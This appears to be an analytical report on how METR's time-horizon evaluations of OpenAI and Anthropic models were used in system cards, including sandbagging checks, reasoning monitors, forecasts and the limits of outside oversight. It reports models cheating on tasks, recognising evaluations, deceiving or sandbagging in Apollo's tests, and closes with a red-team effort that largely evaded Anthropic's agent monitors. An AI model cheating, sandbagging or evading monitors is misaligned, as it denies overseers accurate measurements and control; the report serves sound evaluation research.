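METR had looked for sandbagging in o3's outputs, and with GPT-5 it could also look at some of the reasoning. It used a monitor based on o4-mini to search 789 runs for suspicious reasoning and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. METR notes in its progress report that the AI review did catch many cases of GPT-5 cheating on tasks. This makes the lack of clear evidence of sandbagging more informative, because it shows that the model didn't keep all its misbehavior out of its traces.

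The card gives no accuracy figure for the o4-mini monitor. METR reports that a later monitor, based on GPT-5, caught 79% of the artificial sandbagging examples in a METR dataset. Even a much weaker monitor would probably catch a model that sandbagged in hundreds of runs and wrote about it each time. But the monitor would miss a model that never wrote down its intention, however many runs there were, so the number of runs offers little protection against the most worrying case. METR also found some of GPT-5's traces hard to interpret and could not tell whether they contained important reasoning.

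METR staff read the traces and found that GPT-5 sometimes reasons about being tested and changes its approach to suit the type of evaluation. In one run it correctly named METR's "Fix Embedding" challenge, in which an agent has to repair a small language model whose embeddings (the numbers that represent words) are out of order. In other runs it guessed the wrong evaluation or the wrong organization. Recognizing a test is a precondition for strategic sandbagging, which means choosing to fail it, but it is not evidence that GPT-5 sandbagged.

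Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, reported a related result in the same card. In tests designed to provoke deception, GPT-5 took deceptive actions in roughly 4% of runs, about half of o3's rate. But it was less likely to show awareness of being evaluated in the runs where it acted covertly. OpenAI describes this as correlational evidence that the model partly adjusts its behavior to whether it believes it is being evaluated. The result weakens the assumption that GPT-5 behaves the same way in tests as elsewhere. It does not mean that METR's figure is too low, because Apollo measured deception, not software ability.

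METR accepted that its tests lacked rigorous countermeasures and that a sufficiently capable model could undermine them. It trusted the results anyway because faking them consistently without detection was probably well beyond any current model. This reasoning is nearly circular, since it assumes the model's ability is limited in order to trust a test of that ability. It avoids full circularity by also using evidence from outside the test, which came from experience with earlier models and from OpenAI's information that GPT-5 was not an unusual jump. METR expects to need much more rigorous methods as models approach dangerous levels, perhaps including fine-tuning (further training) to bring out a model's full ability.

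The chapter that OpenAI added to the card in April 2026 gives some support for METR's use of the traces. Across 13 evaluations, monitors with access to GPT-5's reasoning were substantially better at spotting relevant behavior than monitors with access only to its actions. GPT-5 was also bad at following instructions about how to write its reasoning, so it would presumably struggle to keep a plan out of its traces. However, OpenAI didn't test that directly, and it was again assessing its own model.

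### OpenAI's assurances

An outside evaluator cannot learn from test runs alone how a company trained a model, so METR asked OpenAI to answer a new "assurance checklist". The first two columns below paraphrase the assumptions and example answers OpenAI published, and the third gives the reason each assumption matters.

| What METR needed to assume | What OpenAI told METR, for example | What could be wrong otherwise |
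|---|---|---|
| Training gave GPT-5 no incentive to hide relevant information or make the results misleading in some other way | OpenAI did not artificially suppress relevant capabilities and put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning in its traces | A low score or an innocent-looking trace might be a product of training |
| GPT-5's ability to sandbag or sabotage research is no great leap over existing models | The measured capabilities fit the growth in effective training compute, and there is no particular reason to think the traces are harder to monitor than METR would assume | The model might fake results in ways that earlier models could not |
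| METR's results agree with what OpenAI's researchers know | OpenAI knows of no evidence that directly contradicts the core results, and of no elicitation technique or internal tool that drastically improves performance | OpenAI might get far more out of the model than METR did |

"No direct training pressure" does not rule out indirect pressure, which might arise if a company rewards a model for something else and the model's reasoning changes as a side effect. The answers would also be compatible with a tool that improves performance a lot but not "drastically". Readers see only a summary because METR removed additional details and the specific language of the checklist from its public report. It also removed some longer extracts from the traces, though Sato says the redactions did not affect METR's conclusions.

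In its report on OpenAI's next model, METR says it assumed a similar set of answers was true without independently verifying them. It presumably did the same with the answers about GPT-5. The answers are still useful, because if OpenAI had trained the model to hide its reasoning, someone there would have had to mislead METR about it, which is a bigger step than not mentioning it. METR said the background information gave it much higher confidence than it had in earlier pre-deployment evaluations.

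The 2-hour-15-minute estimate comes from METR's own tests, but the claim that it can be trusted is less independent because it depends partly on what OpenAI said about its own model.

### Last in its section

METR's time-horizon estimate appears at the end of the card's section on AI self-improvement. The section opens with OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-5 showed modest improvement across the self-improvement evaluations but did not reach the High level. OpenAI then lists six evaluations in a table, which does not include METR's, and goes through its results on each.

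OpenAI had to decide whether GPT-5 was as useful as the research assistant in its definition of High, and the six evaluations addressed that question more directly. One of the tests asks models to reproduce code changes that OpenAI employees had made, and GPT-5 had the highest score so far. Another uses 20 real problems that had held up major projects at OpenAI and had each taken a team there more than a day to solve. The model gets the code and the records of the original runs and has to find the cause. GPT-5 solved 2%, the best result of any model tested.

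METR's conclusions could not have settled whether GPT-5 was below High. A model could reach High by giving everyone at OpenAI a good research assistant. That would be very valuable, but it would not make anyone ten times as fast, so the model could still be far below METR's danger level. OpenAI does not cite the horizon in its verdict and would presumably have reached the same verdict without it. METR's evaluation did give readers an outside check on the broader claim that GPT-5 was not close to automating research or escaping control.

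Only the biology assessment changed how OpenAI released GPT-5. OpenAI treated the model as High in that category as a precaution and activated the required safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. It took no similar precaution for self-improvement, and METR's result gave it little reason to do so.

### After the best time for mitigations

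Near the end of its passage in the card, METR sharply criticizes the whole exercise. If it had found significant risk of any of the three kinds, the best time to act would already have passed when it received access, because these risks do not depend on a public release. A model that can automate AI research can do so inside the company, and a thief can steal its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) as soon as they exist.

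In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* had listed three dangers that a pre-release test can miss: someone may steal the model, employees may misuse it, or it may pursue unintended goals while the company trains it or uses it internally. Such tests work well for cars and toys, whose main danger is to the people who buy them. METR wanted companies to forecast capabilities earlier and to test for dangerous ones before widespread internal use, at the latest. It also asked for better security and monitoring, and for more openness about models the public can't yet use. It still considered pre-release tests necessary against outside misuse such as cybercrime.

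The GPT-5 launch fits this description well. According to Sato, METR shared an interim report with OpenAI on 1 August, six days before the release. OpenAI was also using the model internally by launch day, when it told customers in *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* (2025) that GPT-5 was helping staff answer questions about its code for reinforcement learning, a main method of training its models, and speeding up their daily work. This is ordinary programming help, far short of a tenfold speed-up, but METR's first risk would arise in this kind of internal use.

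The timing looks worse under OpenAI's own policy, which requires stronger security at High and a halt to development at Critical. Both requirements concern what the company does with a model before or apart from selling it, so a test in the last three weeks before a launch is badly timed for either.

Nothing came too late for GPT-5, because the result was reassuring, but a safety process also has to work when the result is alarming. The better answer to late testing is METR's own, which is to assess risk before or during training, with a margin for further development. If a test of today's model also covers the next one, it comes early for that model. The fourth conclusion is therefore more important than its place at the end of the list suggests, and its vague definition of "incremental" was a real weakness. In its next report, METR put most of its effort into the forecast.

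### The launch posts

The text of OpenAI's main launch post, *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), mentions neither METR nor a time horizon. Its safety passage is about biological risk and names two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, as testing partners. The post refers readers to the system card for more detail.

The post for developers doesn't mention METR either, though the time horizon would have been relevant to its subject. OpenAI advertises GPT-5 as excelling at "long-running agentic tasks" and supports this with a score of 96.7% on the telecom part of τ2-bench, which tests how well a model uses tools to solve customer-service problems. The post also quotes the head of Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, who says GPT-5 can finish complex tasks using long-running background agents. None of this shows how long a task GPT-5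 can complete or how often it fails.

In its launch posts, OpenAI promoted GPT-5's score of 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, as a new record in "real-world coding". In the system card, it lists the same benchmark among its tests for dangerous self-improvement, with a slightly different setting for the length of the model's answers. METR's estimate appeared only in the card.

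## GPT-5.1-Codex-Max: the figure used as a forecast

OpenAI launched GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model for its coding product Codex, on 19 November 2025, three and a half months after GPT-5. METR had already concluded that neither GPT-5 nor a slightly better model was likely to automate AI research or escape human control. It now asked whether Codex-Max was only slightly better than GPT-5, and how capable OpenAI's models might become over the next six months. To answer the second question, METR used the time horizon as the starting point of a forecast.

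OpenAI again places METR's work last under AI self-improvement in its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), in section 5.1.3.6. OpenAI reports that the model improved modestly on all of the company's own tests in this category but did not reach the High level. As with GPT-5, OpenAI does not cite the time horizon to support that conclusion.

### The estimate and its checks

METR estimated a 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a 95% interval from 75 to 350 minutes. The 80% horizon was about 30 minutes, with an interval from 9 to 80. GPT-5's 50% horizon had been 2 hours 17 minutes, and its 80% horizon 26 minutes. Both models attempted the same tasks, so much of the error affects them equally, and the 18% increase in the 50% horizon is more reliable than the wide intervals suggest.

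METR called the result on-trend because it fell between the predictions of a seven-month and a four-month doubling time. Growth measured from GPT-5 alone was slower than both rates, since a seven-month doubling time would have produced an increase of about 40%.

METR then looked for reasons why the estimate might be far too low:

| Change to the analysis or test | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| None | 2 hours 42 minutes |
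| Seven faulty tasks removed | 3 hours 28 minutes |
| Successful cheats counted as successes | 3 hours 50 minutes |
| Both of these changes | about 5 hours 15 minutes |
| OpenAI's Codex scaffold used (rough comparison) | less than 1 hour |

METR found the faulty tasks by reading failed runs from an earlier checkpoint. Some tasks assumed tools the agent did not have, and others had ambiguous instructions. METR calls this procedure highly biased because METR looked only at failures. Removing tasks that a model failed unfairly, while keeping any that it passed too easily, tends to raise its score.

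METR used a monitor based on GPT-5 to check 385 attempts for cheating. The monitor flagged 27, and people confirmed 14 of them as cheats. It had caught 95% of known cheats in a test set from other models, so it probably missed few cheats of similar kinds. Rescoring the 14 attempts, about 4% of the total, as failures lowered the estimate by roughly an hour and the top of the interval from ten hours to six. With the cheats counted as successes and the faulty tasks removed, the interval ran from 2 hours to 17.4. METR considered even that estimate far from concerning.

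The low result in the Codex scaffold is surprising, because OpenAI recommends the model only for Codex and similar environments. METR suspected that OpenAI had designed Codex for slightly different workflows than METR's tasks require. METR also had not been able to run the two scaffolds on exactly the same tasks. In a later check with newer software and the enlarged task suite, METR (2026) found that neither Codex nor Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent, outperformed METR's own scaffolds. That check used GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, not Codex-Max, but it reduces the likelihood that METR's choice of scaffold lowered Codex-Max's result.

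The check for sandbagging was weaker than the one for GPT-5, when METR searched 789 runs. METR examined 81 transcripts with visible reasoning, and only 31 came from tasks in its time-horizon suite. Another 30 came from scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, leak information or let an executive die, and the model took the harmful action in none of them. The other 20 came from a test of strategies for subversion. The monitor flagged seven runs for sandbagging, and METR's reviewers judged all seven to be false alarms. METR says that its evidence is weak and that it is less confident than it would like to be.

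OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, found deception at rates broadly comparable to GPT-5's, but more strategic sandbagging in specific tasks. This does not show that the model underperformed on METR's tests, but it does make METR's small sample of transcripts a more serious limitation. METR's better evidence against sandbagging is that the horizon agreed with other benchmarks, its staff's impressions of the model, and what OpenAI expected from the amount of computation used in training. To produce a misleadingly low horizon, the model would have had to underperform consistently across all of these checks.

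METR also had less than the two weeks that OpenAI mentions in the card. It received one checkpoint on 4 November and another on 7 November. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected the second checkpoint and that it should ideally repeat its tests. METR collected its main results after that notice and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. OpenAI does not mention the bug in the card and says only that METR tested the locked (final) checkpoint.

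### How METR reached 13 hours, and then 20

METR wanted an upper bound on what OpenAI's models could do within six months if progress continued roughly as before. METR calculated it in three steps:

1. A program resampled METR's data many times, much as it does to produce a confidence interval. Each resample gave a horizon for Codex-Max and a growth rate for the horizons of OpenAI's models over the past years.
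2. METR moved the Codex-Max horizon 60 days into the past, because OpenAI might have had an equally capable model in internal use before the launch. It then extended the growth rate from that earlier date.
3. For each future date, METR took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, the value that only one resample in forty exceeded.

Written as a formula, each resample with a horizon h and a doubling time of d days gives a projected horizon of

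H(t) = h × 2^((t + 60) / d)

at t days after the launch. The 97.5th percentile came to 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, which METR describes as a worst case.

The worst case, a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by mid-April, is pessimistic. To reach it from the main estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes, the horizon would have to double about every three months. From the top of the interval, 5 hours 50 minutes, it would have to double a little faster than every six months. The worst case therefore requires very fast growth, a model much more capable than METR estimated, or some of both.

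The 60-day shift raises the projection by about 22% if horizons double every seven months and by about 41% if they double every four. METR chose the 60-day figure before OpenAI had told it anything about internal use. It later received confidential information that made it more confident in its final bound, but readers can't tell whether the real gap was closer to a week or to three months.

April is also only five months after the launch, although METR's conclusion covers six. If the bound kept doubling every three or four months, it would reach 16 or 17 hours by the middle of May. That is still below METR's working ceiling of 20 hours, a round number METR chose because it believed most ways of doing the calculation would stay below it.

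The move from 13 hours to 20 is harder for outsiders to check than the rest of the forecast. METR's list of assurances from OpenAI includes the assumption that METR's reasoning behind the 20-hour ceiling is sound. METR publicly summarizes what OpenAI said about the other assumptions, but for this one it reports only that the company shared confidential information.

The calculation also leaves out the possibility of an algorithmic breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power, because resampling captures only uncertainty about tasks and past growth. METR says that it cannot rule out either development, and that it had been making forward-looking projections for only about eight months. The 97.5th percentile is therefore a bound that assumes the trend holds, not a 97.5% chance that OpenAI's models would stay below it.

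### From 20 hours to low risk

METR had no model with a 20-hour horizon to study, so it described what such a model would still fail to do. The model would succeed less than half the time on software projects that take an expert more than 20 hours, such as rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it, or writing an efficient program that plays ultimate tic-tac-toe optimally. METR expected the 80% horizon to be about a quarter as long, or 5 hours, so the model would fail more than 20% of the time on day-long tasks like building an expert player for an unfamiliar board game.

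METR tested Codex-Max on two projects of more than 20 hours: a program that tells the user when and where to stargaze, and a text adventure game written to a specification. The model made five attempts at each, including runs with an early checkpoint, and failed all ten. GPT-5 had also failed both projects, but one stargazing attempt got notably further than GPT-5's.

METR next argues that agents generally do worse in practice than in tests. It notes that models able to solve many hour-long programming problems had made catastrophic mistakes when stocking a vending machine or organizing a simple party. It also cites its early 2025 trial, in which AI tools failed to speed up experienced developers. METR therefore treats a 20-hour benchmark result as an upper limit on practical ability.

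METR then compares that ability with what each danger requires. A tenfold speed-up leaves researchers a tenth of their original time, and METR argues that reviewing, correcting and understanding an agent's code in detail takes more than a tenth of the time needed to write it, at least in some areas. So a tenfold speed-up would require agents that work with almost no supervision, but an agent that fails a fifth of its day-long tasks needs supervision. This is the most convincing part of the argument because it doesn't depend on whether the ceiling is 15 or 25 hours.

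Rogue replication also needs reliability, because an agent would have to acquire money and computers and keep them while police and fraud investigators tried to stop it. METR thought that agents that do worse in messy settings than in tests were very unlikely to manage this. It concluded that, if the trend held, the overall risk of an AI takeover from OpenAI's models over the next six months was very low.

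The margin was much smaller than for GPT-5, however. The 40-hour level at which METR would start to worry was about 18 times GPT-5's measured horizon, but only twice the new 20-hour ceiling. The ceiling was deliberately pessimistic, so a four-month doubling time doesn't mean that danger was four months away. But six more months of growth at that rate would raise the ceiling from 20 hours to more than 50, so METR could not have extended the same argument to a full year.

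Its evidence about practical usefulness also soon became outdated. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February, new data suggested that more recent models materially sped up software developers. The true effect was probably larger than the raw data indicated, because some developers declined to take part or withheld work they expected AI to speed up. These findings do not come close to showing a tenfold speed-up, but they make the early-2025 trial weaker evidence about agents in 2026.

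As METR acknowledges, the argument also leaves a gap for sabotage, which it covered only in part, under tampering with evidence.

### What OpenAI kept, shortened and left out

OpenAI's card keeps the outline of METR's argument. It copies METR's definitions of the two dangers almost word for word, gives the estimate with its interval, includes the 20-hour ceiling and the reasons for considering it safe, and refers readers to METR's full report. The conclusion is accurate, but most of what OpenAI left out would help a reader judge how much to trust it.

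| Subject | METR's report | OpenAI's card |
|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | About 30 minutes | Not included |
| Forecast | Method, 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and a 20-hour ceiling | Unlikely to reach 20 hours within six months; no method |
| Cheating and faulty tasks | Alternative estimates up to 5 hours 15 minutes | METR's view that neither is a serious problem; no alternative estimates |
| Scaffolds with compaction | Apparently worse than METR's own | Not significantly better than METR's own |
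| OpenAI's assurances | METR had not verified them independently | OpenAI "confirmed" that METR was not missing key information |
| AI takeover | The reason for studying the two dangers | Not mentioned in METR's section |
| OpenAI's right to review METR's report | Stated at the top | Not mentioned in METR's section |

The difference over scaffolds affects how readers see the product, because compaction was the model's main new feature. When a session nears the limit of how much text the model can take in at once, the model prunes its history, keeps the important parts and continues. OpenAI warns in the card that METR may not have made full use of this feature, and adds that METR did not find a significant improvement with it. METR had tried two other scaffolds, Codex and a simple one with automatic compaction, and found that both seemed to do worse than its own. OpenAI's wording is accurate,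 since a worse result is not a significant improvement, but few readers would guess from it that the time horizon with Codex was below an hour.

OpenAI's wording is also stronger than the assurances that METR summarizes. As with GPT-5, those assurances cover only evidence that directly contradicts the core results and only techniques that drastically improve performance, so METR could still have lacked something important. The card omits two assurances that are new since GPT-5. OpenAI said that it was not relying on Codex-Max for critical safety or evaluation work, and that the model could not perform security-critical functions without some human oversight. Both concern OpenAI's internal use of the model, where METR thinks the dangers could begin.

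METR conducted the evaluation under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. The two organizations informally understood that this review would cover confidential information, and METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". The same warning would have been useful in the system card.

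OpenAI's closest decision at this launch was about cybersecurity, where its Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model had not reached the High threshold. OpenAI expected its models to reach it soon. It attributes much of the improvement in cybersecurity to the model's ability to handle long tasks, but does not use METR's horizon in that assessment. The group also recommended that OpenAI continue to make sure outside testers get the best performance out of models. Irregular, a company that tested the model's hacking skills, had not had time to experiment extensively with compaction either.

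### How the forecast held up

OpenAI released four more major models before the six months ended in May 2026. METR added GPT-5.2 to its public list on 4 February, GPT-5.3-Codex on 20 February and GPT-5.4 on 10 April. It has published no estimate for GPT-5.5.

| Model | Release | Task suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 1.0 | 2 h 42 min | about 30 min |
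| The same model, retested | | 1.1 | 3 h 57 min | 41 min |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 1.1 | 6 h 34 min | 55 min |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5 February 2026 | 1.1 | 6 h 30 min | 47 min |
| GPT-5.4 | 5 March 2026 | 1.1, after correction | 5 h 42 min | 54 min |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 April 2026 | none | no estimate | no estimate |

The estimates for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex predate METR's March correction, which lowered recent estimates, so the apparent decline to GPT-5.4 may not be real.

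All three measured models stayed well below the forecast's upper bound of 13 hours 25 minutes. Adjusting for the change of suite makes the comparison even more favorable to the forecast. METR's later table gives Codex-Max 173 minutes on the old suite, slightly more than the original report does. Codex-Max's horizon was 37% longer on the new suite, and GPT-5's was 55% longer. Scaling the bound by those two factors gives roughly 18 to 21 hours, about three times the estimates for the later models. The conversion is crude because the new suite did not change every model's horizon by the same proportion.

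A bound that pessimistic is easy to satisfy, so the central trend is a better test. Extrapolating from Codex-Max's horizon on the new suite gives about 5 hours 35 minutes at GPT-5.4's release with a seven-month doubling time, and about 7 hours 15 minutes with a four-month doubling time. The actual estimate was 5 hours 42 minutes, just above the slower trend, so METR was right that OpenAI's measured progress would stay on trend, at least until March.

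The models were also less reliable than METR had allowed for. METR had assumed that the 80% horizon would be about a quarter as long as the 50% horizon, but for these three models the ratio was between a sixth and an eighth. METR found that other reasonable curves can double the 80% horizons of recent models, which would raise the ratio to roughly a quarter. Even then, the 80% horizons would be about two hours at most, compared with the 5 hours used in the argument about risk.

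Dan (2026), in *2026-02-05 Daily Ai News*, gives an interval for GPT-5.2 of 3 hours 20 minutes to 17 hours 30 minutes, so its true horizon could have exceeded the unadjusted bound. The treatment of cheating also mattered more for GPT-5.4 than for Codex-Max. Smith, writing for the news site gentic.news, reports a horizon for GPT-5.4 of about 5.7 hours under METR's usual scoring and about 13 hours if cheats count as successes, which is almost exactly the original bound.

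The last month of the forecast is untested because there is no estimate for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol provides some indirect evidence, since under METR's 60-day assumption OpenAI would have had a model of its ability internally by late April. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.3 hours, is below the bound, but only because METR counted cheats as failures.

METR might not have been able to tell whether the forecast had clearly failed in any case. On the old suite, even a hypothetical agent that matched the best result of any model on each task had a horizon of only about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the faulty tasks, and METR calls these figures significantly biased upward. On the new suite, METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. The 20-hour ceiling was useful in an argument about risk, but METR therefore had no precise way to tell when a model had passed it.

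### Running for 24 hours

OpenAI gave customers a much longer time than METR's 2-hour-42-minute horizon. Its launch post, *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025), says the model "can work independently for hours at a time" and worked for "more than 24 hours" on some tasks in OpenAI's own tests. According to the post, the model keeps revising its work and fixing test failures until it succeeds. The post doesn't mention METR or its estimate, though it refers readers to the system card for outside evaluations.

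The two figures are compatible because OpenAI measured how long the model kept running, while METR measured how long people take to complete its tasks. A slower model would run longer on the same task without being able to do anything harder. METR's figure is for a 50% success rate, but OpenAI does not say how many of the 24-hour runs succeeded or how long a person would have needed for the same work.

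Reading the 24 hours as a time horizon would greatly exaggerate the model's ability. A curve through its two published horizons predicts success on only about 14% of tasks that take a person 24 hours. That percentage is rough because METR had few tasks near that length, but the model also failed all ten attempts at the two longest projects, which suggests a low success rate too.

More running time did not help much in METR's tests either, since most of the large token budget brought only modest gains. Long runs may be more useful for large refactors, which reorganize existing code without changing what it does. OpenAI's post uses one as its example. A customer may well value an agent that can make hundreds of small edits overnight, but METR would not count separable edits as one long task.

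Press coverage blurred the distinction between the model's running time and the length of a task. The Decoder said in its headline that the model could handle engineering tasks spanning 24 hours. METR's estimate also reached the public as news about capability, although OpenAI had left it out of the launch post. The online review *ChatGPT 5.1 Codex Max* called the model a new high on METR's graph.

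In a less prominent part of the launch post, OpenAI says that 95% of its engineers use Codex every week and that they have shipped roughly 70% more pull requests (proposed code changes) since adopting it. This claim is more relevant to METR's question about AI research because it is evidence about AI speeding up work inside an AI company, though more code changes do not necessarily mean faster research, and 70% is far from tenfold. OpenAI published it as a selling point but did not discuss it in the card's section on self-improvement. In the same post, OpenAI tells developers to review the agent's work before using it and not to let Codex replace human reviewers. METR's argument against a tenfold speed-up depends on the time such reviews take.

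## Anthropic's system cards from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Opus 5

OpenAI printed METR's time horizon in four system cards in 2025. For the Claude models that Anthropic launched between May 2025 and July 2026, METR published its estimate after the launch or not at all, so no card could quote a published figure. Anthropic used one of METR's tasks in the card for Claude Opus 4. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview, it reported that METR had tested the model but left out the result. Otherwise it judged AI research automation mainly on its own evidence:

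| Model | Launch | Main evidence on AI research automation | METR's 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | Software bugs, one METR task, Anthropic's own tasks, staff survey | Published after launch |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | Software bugs, own tasks, staff survey | Published 30 September |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | Software bugs, own tasks, staff survey | 4 h 49 min, published 19 December |
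| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | Survey of 16 employees | About 14.5 h, published 20 February; later corrected to 12 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | Daily use, survey of 18 employees, index of benchmarks | At least 16 h, published 8 May |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | By July 2026 | Daily use, pace of progress | None by August |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | Daily use, index of benchmarks, internal measures of acceleration | None by August |

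### One METR task, then none

Anthropic tested Opus 4 on one task from METR, the same one it had used for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in which a model writes a program to remove near-duplicate entries from a file. The task appears in the Opus 4 card under the heading "METR data deduplication". Claude 3.7 Sonnet had succeeded in 13% of its attempts, and a rate below 20% was taken to rule out the ability to do two-to-eight-hour software tasks. Opus 4 succeeded in 32.6%, according to *Primers • Claude 4*, an online summary of the results, so the task no longer ruled the ability out. But Opus 4 solved an average of 16.6 of Anthropic's 42 hard SWE-bench problems, or 40%, below that test's threshold of 50%.

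The two tests gave conflicting results for the same ability, so METR's time horizon would have been a useful third measure. METR estimated horizons for Opus 4 and its successor, Opus 4.1, but too late to be included in either model's system card.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* no longer includes the METR task. Its autonomy tests are the SWE-bench problems, two suites of Anthropic's own research tasks, and a staff survey. The Opus 4.5 card uses the same tests. METR added Sonnet 4.5 to its public list one day after the launch. METR says an evaluation typically takes at least one to two weeks, so it probably started this one before the release and may have had a preliminary estimate while Anthropic was finishing the card.

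Twenty-five days after the release of Claude Opus 4.5, METR estimated its 50% time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes. The upper end of the confidence interval was 20 hours 25 minutes, which METR attributed to a shortage of long tasks in its suite. It said it would be surprised if the true horizon exceeded 20 hours. The model's 80% horizon was 27 minutes, slightly shorter than that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

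A curve through these two horizons predicts that Opus 4.5 would succeed on about 63% of two-hour tasks and 43% of eight-hour tasks. The same calculation gives 30% and 9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had placed below its two-to-eight-hour checkpoint. METR's figure would have suggested that Opus 4.5 had reached the checkpoint, which was an early warning rather than a formal threshold. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 under ASL-3, the third of its safety standards.

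### Opus 4.6 and a survey of 16 employees

Anthropic also released Claude Opus 4.6 under ASL-3. METR published its first estimate of the model's time horizon, about 14.5 hours, 15 days after the launch. In March, METR corrected the estimate to 11 hours 59 minutes.

By then, Opus 4.6 passed so many of Anthropic's own tests that the company could no longer use most of them as evidence that the model lacked the abilities needed to automate research. In its February 2026 Risk Report, which covers all its models, Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from a model automating research in any field was very low. The main evidence was a survey of 16 employees on whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. Anthropic reported that none of them believed it could.

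METR reviewed this part of the Risk Report and published its review on 8 May (METR, 2026). It agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It would likely have disagreed with the conclusion if it had needed to rely on that evidence alone.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest probability employees could choose in the survey was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". The survey would have looked equally reassuring whether all 16 employees privately put the chance at 40% or at zero. METR recommended adding an option such as less than 1%, or letting people enter any percentage.

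The way Anthropic collected the answers may also have lowered them. Anthropic told employees at the start that the survey was a main input for ruling the higher safety level, ASL-4, in or out. The crucial question came in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Anthropic followed up with the five people who gave an answer other than "unlikely" and reported that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not follow up in the same way with people whose answers implied low risk. METR received only summaries and saw no sign of strong pressure in them.

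One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", but counted the missing answer as a no. METR more accurately reports that, after the follow-up, fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one did not say.

METR also doubted that employees can estimate such things well. In its 2025 trial, developers had believed that AI was making them faster when it was slowing them down. Even if the employees' answers had been perfect, ruling out full automation would not have ruled out the danger. An AI system that wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analyzed the results could speed up progress enormously while people still chose the direction of research.

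METR accepted Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence from outside the Risk Report. It cites its own evaluation results and the absence of credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research, months after the model's public release. METR's time horizons for Claude models are among the public evidence that informed its view. In March, METR (2026) had also listed the Opus 4.6 horizon as evidence in its review of Anthropic's separate sabotage risk report.

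METR used its figure as evidence about the risk from Opus 4.6, but in its own documents and more than a month after the launch. METR doesn't explain how a 12-hour horizon supports the conclusion. Twelve hours is less than a third of the 40 hours at which METR had said, when it assessed GPT-5, that it would start to worry. The other outside evidence, a lack of bad news since the release, could not have helped Anthropic decide whether to release the model.

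Anthropic responded mostly through private correspondence. It gave METR details of how staff used the model, results from an index of benchmarks, and examples of the model's mistakes. METR considered this meaningful additional evidence of low risk, but still not enough without METR's own evidence. METR also expected Anthropic to correct the survey count and to add the word "modest" where the Risk Report mentions improvements to the scaffold. It therefore wrote one version of its review for the report as it stood on 27 April and another that assumed these changes, which do not address the main objections.

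The pilot's terms allowed Anthropic to veto publication of the whole review, but it did not do so and requested no redactions. METR wants future agreements to limit a company's control to redacting sensitive information.

### METR's missing number for Mythos Preview

While METR's review was under way, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model to which the review did not apply. Anthropic had put an early version into wide internal use on 24 February 2026, after a 24-hour check of its behavior. METR tested an early version for risk assessment during a limited window in March, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. METR estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

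Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview on 7 April. In the section on outside testing of autonomy, Anthropic writes that METR and Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, both tested the model before release, and that it incorporated their findings into its "overall risk assessment". It doesn't report what either group found, or mention their findings when it explains its conclusion about AI research automation.

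METR added the estimate to its public list on 8 May, a month after the launch, with its warning about measurements above 16 hours. The card omits the estimate, but the same section describes another outside test that also used an early snapshot and that Anthropic calls "severely time constrained", so the estimate's imprecision and its use of an early version may not explain the omission. The testers, whom Anthropic does not name, gave the model an unpublished machine-learning problem. Mythos Preview rediscovered four of its five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. The testers estimated that an experienced research engineer would need between several days and a week to develop, test and implement those insights. They also found that the model judged its own ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions.

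The card left out METR's estimates, which gave mixed evidence that this test could not provide. The interval for the 50% horizon included the 40-hour warning level from METR's report on GPT-5, so the measurement did not rule out that the model had passed it. The 80% horizon, however, was far below METR's other warning level of 8 hours.

On the same day, Anthropic also published *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which covers a different danger, that Mythos Preview might deliberately act against the company's interests. The argument hardly depends on how long a task the model can do. Anthropic assumes that the model may be able to carry out every harmful plan it considers, given enough computation, no monitoring, and the chance to fail and try again. The argument relies instead on the model's limited ability to act secretly and on Anthropic's own monitoring. A METR staff member tested that monitoring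 by spending three weeks trying to get past the system that watches Anthropic's internal AI agents, and the monitors caught almost none of the attacks that used the best strategy.

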